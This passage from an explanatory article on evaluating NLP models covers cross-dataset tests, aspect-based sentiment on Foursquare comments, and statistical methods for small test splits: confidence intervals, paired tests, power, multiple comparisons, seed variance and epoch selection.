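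Calderon and colleagues conclude that large source drops often reflect a harder target domain and that tests on deliberately difficult data make models look less robust than they are. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop but only 6% of the variation in the target drop. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the difference in difficulty is one of the two terms in the source drop. For aspect-based sentiment, the task that concerns restaurant reviews, difficulty explained only 27% of the variation in the source drop of fine-tuned models, so the conclusion is weaker there.

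The target drop has weaknesses too. It needs labelled training data from the target, which are often missing. A model trained on B can also learn B's surface cues and its annotators' habits. If B's annotators label every lukewarm remark neutral, a model trained on B will learn this and one trained on A won't. This difference in labelling increases the target drop and can be mistaken for a failure to understand the text.

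Measuring the target drop on a stress-test split requires a second classifier trained on texts selected by the same rule. A researcher could train one classifier on the 314 pooled training instances that meet the negation rule and another on 314 randomly chosen instances, then test both on the negation split. If both score 75%, the split's sentences are hard to learn from so few examples of either kind. If the first scores 85% and the second 75%, the selected data provide something that ordinary training data lack, perhaps more examples of negation or only a higher share of negative labels.

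### The Foursquare reviews

A good cross-dataset test changes the texts but keeps the labelling rules. Brun and Nikoulina built one from restaurant comments on Foursquare, an app for finding and rating places. They randomly chose 585 comments, containing 1,006 sentences, from about 215,000 written in English between 2009 and 2018. An expert in the 2016 SemEval guidelines used them to label the sample.

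The SemEval reviews and the Foursquare comments share a domain and a meaning of "neutral", but differ in writers, places and period. The SemEval reviews came from a New York website in 2006, and the Foursquare comments came from all over the world. The Foursquare comments also have shorter sentences, averaging 8.0 words instead of 12.8, and many contain emojis, which the SemEval reviews don't.

Brun and Nikoulina trained several systems on SemEval and tested them on both datasets. The table shows results for two of them, one that relies on a grammatical parser and word lists, and one built from neural networks. The first two scores are F1 and the third is accuracy, all in percent. For the sentiment test, the systems received the correct aspects.

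| System | Test data | Finding aspect terms | Finding aspect categories | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser and word lists | SemEval | 75.3 | 70.4 | 87.3 |
| Parser and word lists | Foursquare | 68.9 | 63.8 | 88.7 |
| Neural networks | SemEval | 61.1 | 69.9 | 80.2 |
| Neural networks | Foursquare | 47.9 | 62.9 | 86.0 |

Both systems got worse at finding aspects but better at classifying sentiment. A single score for the whole task would have hidden this difference. This pattern may also help explain the large drops that Calderon and colleagues found for aspect-based sentiment, since their models probably had to find the aspects too.

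Unfamiliar vocabulary caused part of the loss. When Brun and Nikoulina gave the neural system word representations learned from unlabelled Foursquare comments, its score for finding aspect terms on Foursquare rose from 47.9% to 54.5%, and its score for categories rose from 62.9% to 66.4%. Commenters often call waiters by their first names. In these representations, "waiter" was grouped with "Melissa" and "Kyle", a connection that a system trained on the SemEval reviews would have had little chance to learn.

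Brun and Nikoulina attribute the better sentiment scores on Foursquare comments to shorter sentences, which rarely contain more than one opinion. They didn't test this, and they don't report how many labels are positive, so the comments may just contain more praise that is easy to classify. Comparing SemEval and Foursquare sentences of equal length, with the same share of each label, would distinguish between the two explanations.

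The source drop for sentiment is negative for both systems, at −1.4 and −5.8 points. The target drop is unknown because Brun and Nikoulina did not train a system on Foursquare. Other researchers could measure it, since NAVER LABS Europe's *Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis Dataset* page offers the labelled comments for academic use. They could train one classifier on half of the Foursquare comments and another on the same number of SemEval sentences, then test both on the remaining Foursquare comments. Labelling habits are less likely to differ between the datasets because they share guidelines, though one expert labelled all the Foursquare comments and may have had individual habits.

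The same comments could also supply new stress-test splits, but Xia and colleagues' negation rule would select very few of them, because it requires more than 40 subwords and the comments average eight words per sentence. A rule without the length condition would select more.

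## Scoring small subsets

Xia and colleagues tested their model on the three splits with and without DepthGRU, the component that combines DeBERTa's layers. They trained each version three times, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the mean macro-F1 in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Split | With DepthGRU | Without DepthGRU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
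| Long | 78.44 (0.76) | 76.93 (2.14) | 1.51 |
| Conflict | 76.88 (10.80) | 71.32 (6.29) | 5.56 |
| Negation | 80.62 (1.49) | 77.69 (3.36) | 2.93 |

Macro-F1 is higher with DepthGRU on every split, and Xia and colleagues conclude that the component contributes materially on such sentences. But the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With three runs per version, the standard error of a difference is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For the long split, this is √((0.76² + 2.14²) / 3), or 1.31 points. A difference would have to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The observed differences are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4 times their standard errors.

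Accuracy changes even less. On the negation split it is 83.81% with DepthGRU and 82.86% without. If each run covered 70 instances instead of the listed 77, those figures correspond to 176 and 174 correct answers out of 210 over three runs, so DepthGRU's apparent benefit is two correct answers. The standard deviations support this reconstruction. With DepthGRU, only runs of 57, 59 and 60 correct answers total 176 and give the published deviation of 2.18 points. Without it, only 56, 58 and 60 fit.

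If DepthGRU mattered most on difficult sentences, removing it should lower accuracy more there than elsewhere. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on the long split and 1.0 on the negation split, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 on the four official test sets.

### Six neutral instances

Xia and colleagues suggest that DepthGRU mainly helps with rare labels and hard cases, because macro-F1 drops without it while accuracy stays fairly stable. A few lucky answers on a rare label would produce the same pattern. Xia and colleagues also warn that the conflict split has very few neutral instances, which matters all the more because the split's listed total is only six.

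The F1 score for a label is 2 × correct outputs of the label / (all outputs of the label + true instances of the label). Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.97 for both positive and negative, and never outputs "neutral" by mistake.

| Neutral instances correct | F1 for neutral | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64.7% |
| 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 74.2% |
| 2 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 86.9% |
| 4 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 91.3% |

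Getting three right instead of two adds 5.6 points, as much as the difference between the two versions on this split. If the model also mislabels two other instances as neutral, the gain is 4.8 points. Three runs that got zero, two and three right would average 77.6% with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, close to the published figures for the model with DepthGRU.

Researchers can show this by reporting counts for each label, such as "three of six neutral instances correct". They could also average F1 over only the positive and negative labels on this split, provided they decide this before seeing the scores.

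### An interval for one score

Suppose a model classifies 59 of 70 texts correctly, or 84%. On another 70 texts of the same kind, it would probably score slightly differently. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the model's accuracy on all such texts, calculated by a method whose range contains the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of instances. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for language model tests, but the formula relies on large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval has zero width if a model gets every item right. In their simulations with 100 items, textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

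They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, 59 correct answers out of 70 give a Wilson interval of 0.825 ± 0.085, or about 74% to 91%. For three correct answers out of six neutral instances, the interval runs from 19% to 81%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval after simulating tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would report none for the neutral labels on either the conflict or the negation split.

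Macro-F1 needs another method because it isn't an average over instances. For the F1 score of a yes-or-no task, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model to generate thousands of plausible tables of right and wrong answers, calculate F1 for each and take the middle 95% of the scores. Their model starts with one imaginary item in every cell of the table. With three labels, this would add three imaginary neutral instances to the six real ones in the conflict split, enough to strongly affect the result.

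### Aspects of the same sentence

These intervals assume instances are independent, but one odd sentence can cause errors on all its aspects. If the negation split has 2.8 aspects per sentence, as the long split probably does, its 70 instances come from only about 25 sentences.

Miller corrects for this by adding a term for instances that belong together:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

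SE is the ordinary standard error, s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum covers every ordered pair of different instances from the same sentence. The correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

If the correlation between answers about the same sentence in the negation split is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (2.8 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.54. The 70 instances are then equivalent to about 45 independent ones, and the interval for 84% widens to roughly 71% to 92%.

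The correction can also shrink the interval. Suppose each conflict sentence has one positive and one negative aspect. A classifier that ignores the aspect and always answers either positive or negative gets exactly one of the two right in each sentence. It scores 50% on any sample of such sentences, so the clustered standard error is zero.

Resampling whole sentences takes the same dependence into account and also works for macro-F1:

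1. Draw sentences at random from the split, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many sentences as the split.
2. Include every aspect of each drawn sentence, with both models' answers.
3. Calculate the difference between the models' scores.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both found that most resampling methods give intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. Resampling is reasonable for the long split, which has perhaps 170 sentences. With 25 sentences, researchers should treat the interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

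### Comparing two models on the same instances

Overlapping confidence intervals don't settle whether one of two models is better, because the same test sentences tend to be difficult for both. A paired test removes the effect of this shared difficulty. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, McNemar's test uses only the instances where exactly one model is right. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. Suppose model A gets 59 of 70 instances right and model B gets 54.

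| | Only A right | Only B right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Many disagreements | 10 | 5 | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if the models are equally good. These figures use the mid-p version that Arawjo recommends, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The accuracies are the same in both rows, but only the first row gives significant evidence that A is better. Published averages are therefore not enough for this test, and researchers should release each model's answers.

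DepthGRU's average lead on the negation split is two-thirds of an instance per run. Even if it led by one whole instance and the models agreed on all the others, the p-value would be 0.5.

McNemar's test also treats aspects of the same sentence as independent. To avoid this, a researcher can randomly swap the two models' answers for whole sentences, recalculate the difference between the models, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

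### How many instances are enough?

The probability that a test detects a real difference is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison at the 5% level, the approximate number of instances needed is

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of instances on which only one model is right and δ is the difference in accuracy. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% level and the 80% power. A three-point difference requires these numbers:

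| Share on which only one model is right | Instances needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 436 |
| 10% | 872 |
| 15% | 1,308 |

If two models with accuracies of 84% and 87% were tested on different sentences, each would need about 2,160 instances for the difference to be detected reliably. Dependence between aspects increases all these sample sizes, by about half in the earlier example. The long split might then be large enough only if the models rarely disagreed. The negation split is large enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points, assuming that the models disagree on 15% of instances and that the instances are independent.

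A significant result on such a small set is also likely to be exaggerated. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in language research generally. With 70 instances and 15% disagreement, a difference must reach about nine points to be significant. If the true difference is three points, any significant result in the right direction overstates it about threefold.

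Researchers who need more instances could have a language model label new reviews, but its errors can bias the comparison. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which corrects for this with a smaller random sample of human labels. Suppose a classifier is 88% accurate on 1,000 new instances when measured against the language model's labels. People also label a random 100 of these, on which the classifier is 87% accurate against the language model's labels and 84% against the human labels. The basic method subtracts this three-point gap from 88%, giving an estimate of 85%. In Arawjo's simulations, using a moderately accurate labelling model made estimates about as precise as having 1.5 times as many human labels.

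### Testing several subsets

Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. Comparing two equally good models on three splits with two measures gives six tests. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 26%.

Holm's method controls this risk. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040 for the three splits, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050. Testing stops at the second p-value, so only the first result remains significant, although all three are below 0.05.

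The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and would accept all three, because it limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of getting even one. It suits a first search through many subsets for possible weaknesses. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies either method to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Arawjo favours the Romano-Wolf method when tests share items, as tests on overlapping splits do, but only with at least 30 items.

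A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't work if researchers leave tests out. Xia and colleagues compared their full model with a simpler one that lacks both of its main parts, including DepthGRU. Across three seeds, they report significant gains in macro-F1 on three of the four official test sets, with p-values below 0.004. Their table of significance tests omits the fourth set, the 2015 restaurant data. The scores they list elsewhere show gains of 3.29, 3.80 and 0.92 points on that set, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.09.

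The low p-values elsewhere are also limited to the sentences tested. They provide evidence that another training run would favour the full model on those sentences, but the test doesn't measure how much the result would change with new ones.

### Variation between seeds

The negation split has only 70 instances, which gives a standard error of about 4.3 points even if the instances are independent. Using only three training runs gives a separate standard error of 2.18/√3, or 1.3 points. Running more seeds would reduce only the second error, and reducing the first would require more test sentences.

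On other stress tests, seeds matter far more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS items that swap subject and object, like the earlier pair about the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A researcher with one run could have concluded that BERT ignores word order or that it often uses it, depending on the seed.

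These runs seem to have learned different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. Models that handled word order relatively well and models that relied on shared words were in separate regions of weight space, each with low training error.

D'Amour and colleagues also varied the seed used in pretraining. They pretrained BERT five times and trained each version 20 times on MultiNLI. Ordinary accuracy stayed within about one point, but stress test scores varied much more, partly because of the pretraining seed. Ranking the 100 models by ordinary accuracy barely predicted their order on the negation test, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.09 on its two versions. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that one stress test result describes one trained model rather than an architecture.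 Xia and colleagues tested DepthGRU on the splits with only one pretrained DeBERTa, so their three seeds don't cover variation from pretraining.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why some tests are so unstable. They trained each model ten times and divided the variance of its accuracy into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) × Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

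N is the number of items, and Cᵢ is 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers items that change individually between runs. The second covers pairs of items and is large when many items change together. The table gives the square roots for BERT, in percentage points.

| Test | Total | Individual items | Items changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
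| SNLI-hard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Appended negation phrase | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Arithmetic | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Programs generated the items in the last three tests, so many items are similar and a model tends to get similar ones all right or all wrong. Adding more items from the same templates would barely reduce the variation in scores between seeds. Scores are much more stable on SNLI-hard, which is a subset of ordinary SNLI items. Splits of real reviews probably resemble SNLI-hard, so their small size is likely a bigger problem than variation between seeds.

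Only some of the variation between runs reflects differences in model quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs on a paraphrase recognition task. BERT-base's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21, so most of the variation came from how well each run happened to suit that test set. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

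### Language models and prompts

Researchers usually can't retrain a commercial language model they are testing, but its answers can vary between attempts. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Further repetition can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions still adds uncertainty.

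Making a model's answers less random doesn't solve this. In another of Miller's examples, the model would always get a question right after the change if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. Its answers to each question no longer vary, but its scores differ more between questions.

The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with several paraphrases of each question. The researchers resample whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent samples. A researcher with restaurant reviews should resample whole sentences for the same reason. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported for typical language model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

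Changing the instructions may act more like changing the seed, shifting the answers on many reviews at once. Researchers should therefore try several instructions and report how much the scores vary. Reporting only the instruction with the best test score is the same mistake as using the test set to decide when to stop training.

### Choosing the best epoch

Training usually takes several epochs, or passes through the training data, and accuracy fluctuates from one to the next. Researchers normally choose the epoch that scores best on development data, a separate labelled set. Xia and colleagues had no such set, so in their main experiments they trained for up to 30 epochs and reported the best test score from each run.

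Picking the epoch with the best test score inflates the result even if no epoch is better than another. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 84% after every epoch, and its test scores vary with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 30 independent scores would average about 88%. Neighbouring epochs produce similar models, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It is greatest on small subsets, where a few answers can move the score by several points.

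Reporting the best of 30 scores for each of two versions of a model can still favor one of them. If one version's scores fluctuate by two points and the other's by one, the first gains about two points more. This choice also affects comparisons with other researchers' models, unless they made it too. On the 2014 restaurant reviews, Xia and colleagues' model leads the best earlier result they list by 0.38 points, or about four answers.

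It is better to set aside about a tenth of the training sentences as development data, keeping all aspects of a sentence in the same split. The researcher chooses the epoch and other settings on the development data, then scores the chosen model once on the test set. Fixing the number of epochs in advance also avoids the problem and leaves all the training data available for training.

Ordinary development data may be a poor guide to performance on a stress test. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on standard inference datasets rose and fell together during training but had little connection with scores on several stress tests. When they used 80% of each stress test to choose the epoch and the other 20% to score it, average accuracy on the arithmetic test rose from 41.1% to 48.2%. The results still varied considerably between seeds.

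The negation split has 70 test instances, and 20% of them would be only 14, too few for development data. The split's selection rule also picks out 314 instances from the training set. After removing any sentences that also appear in the test set, a researcher could set aside about 100 of the training instances as development data and keep all 70 test instances for the final score.
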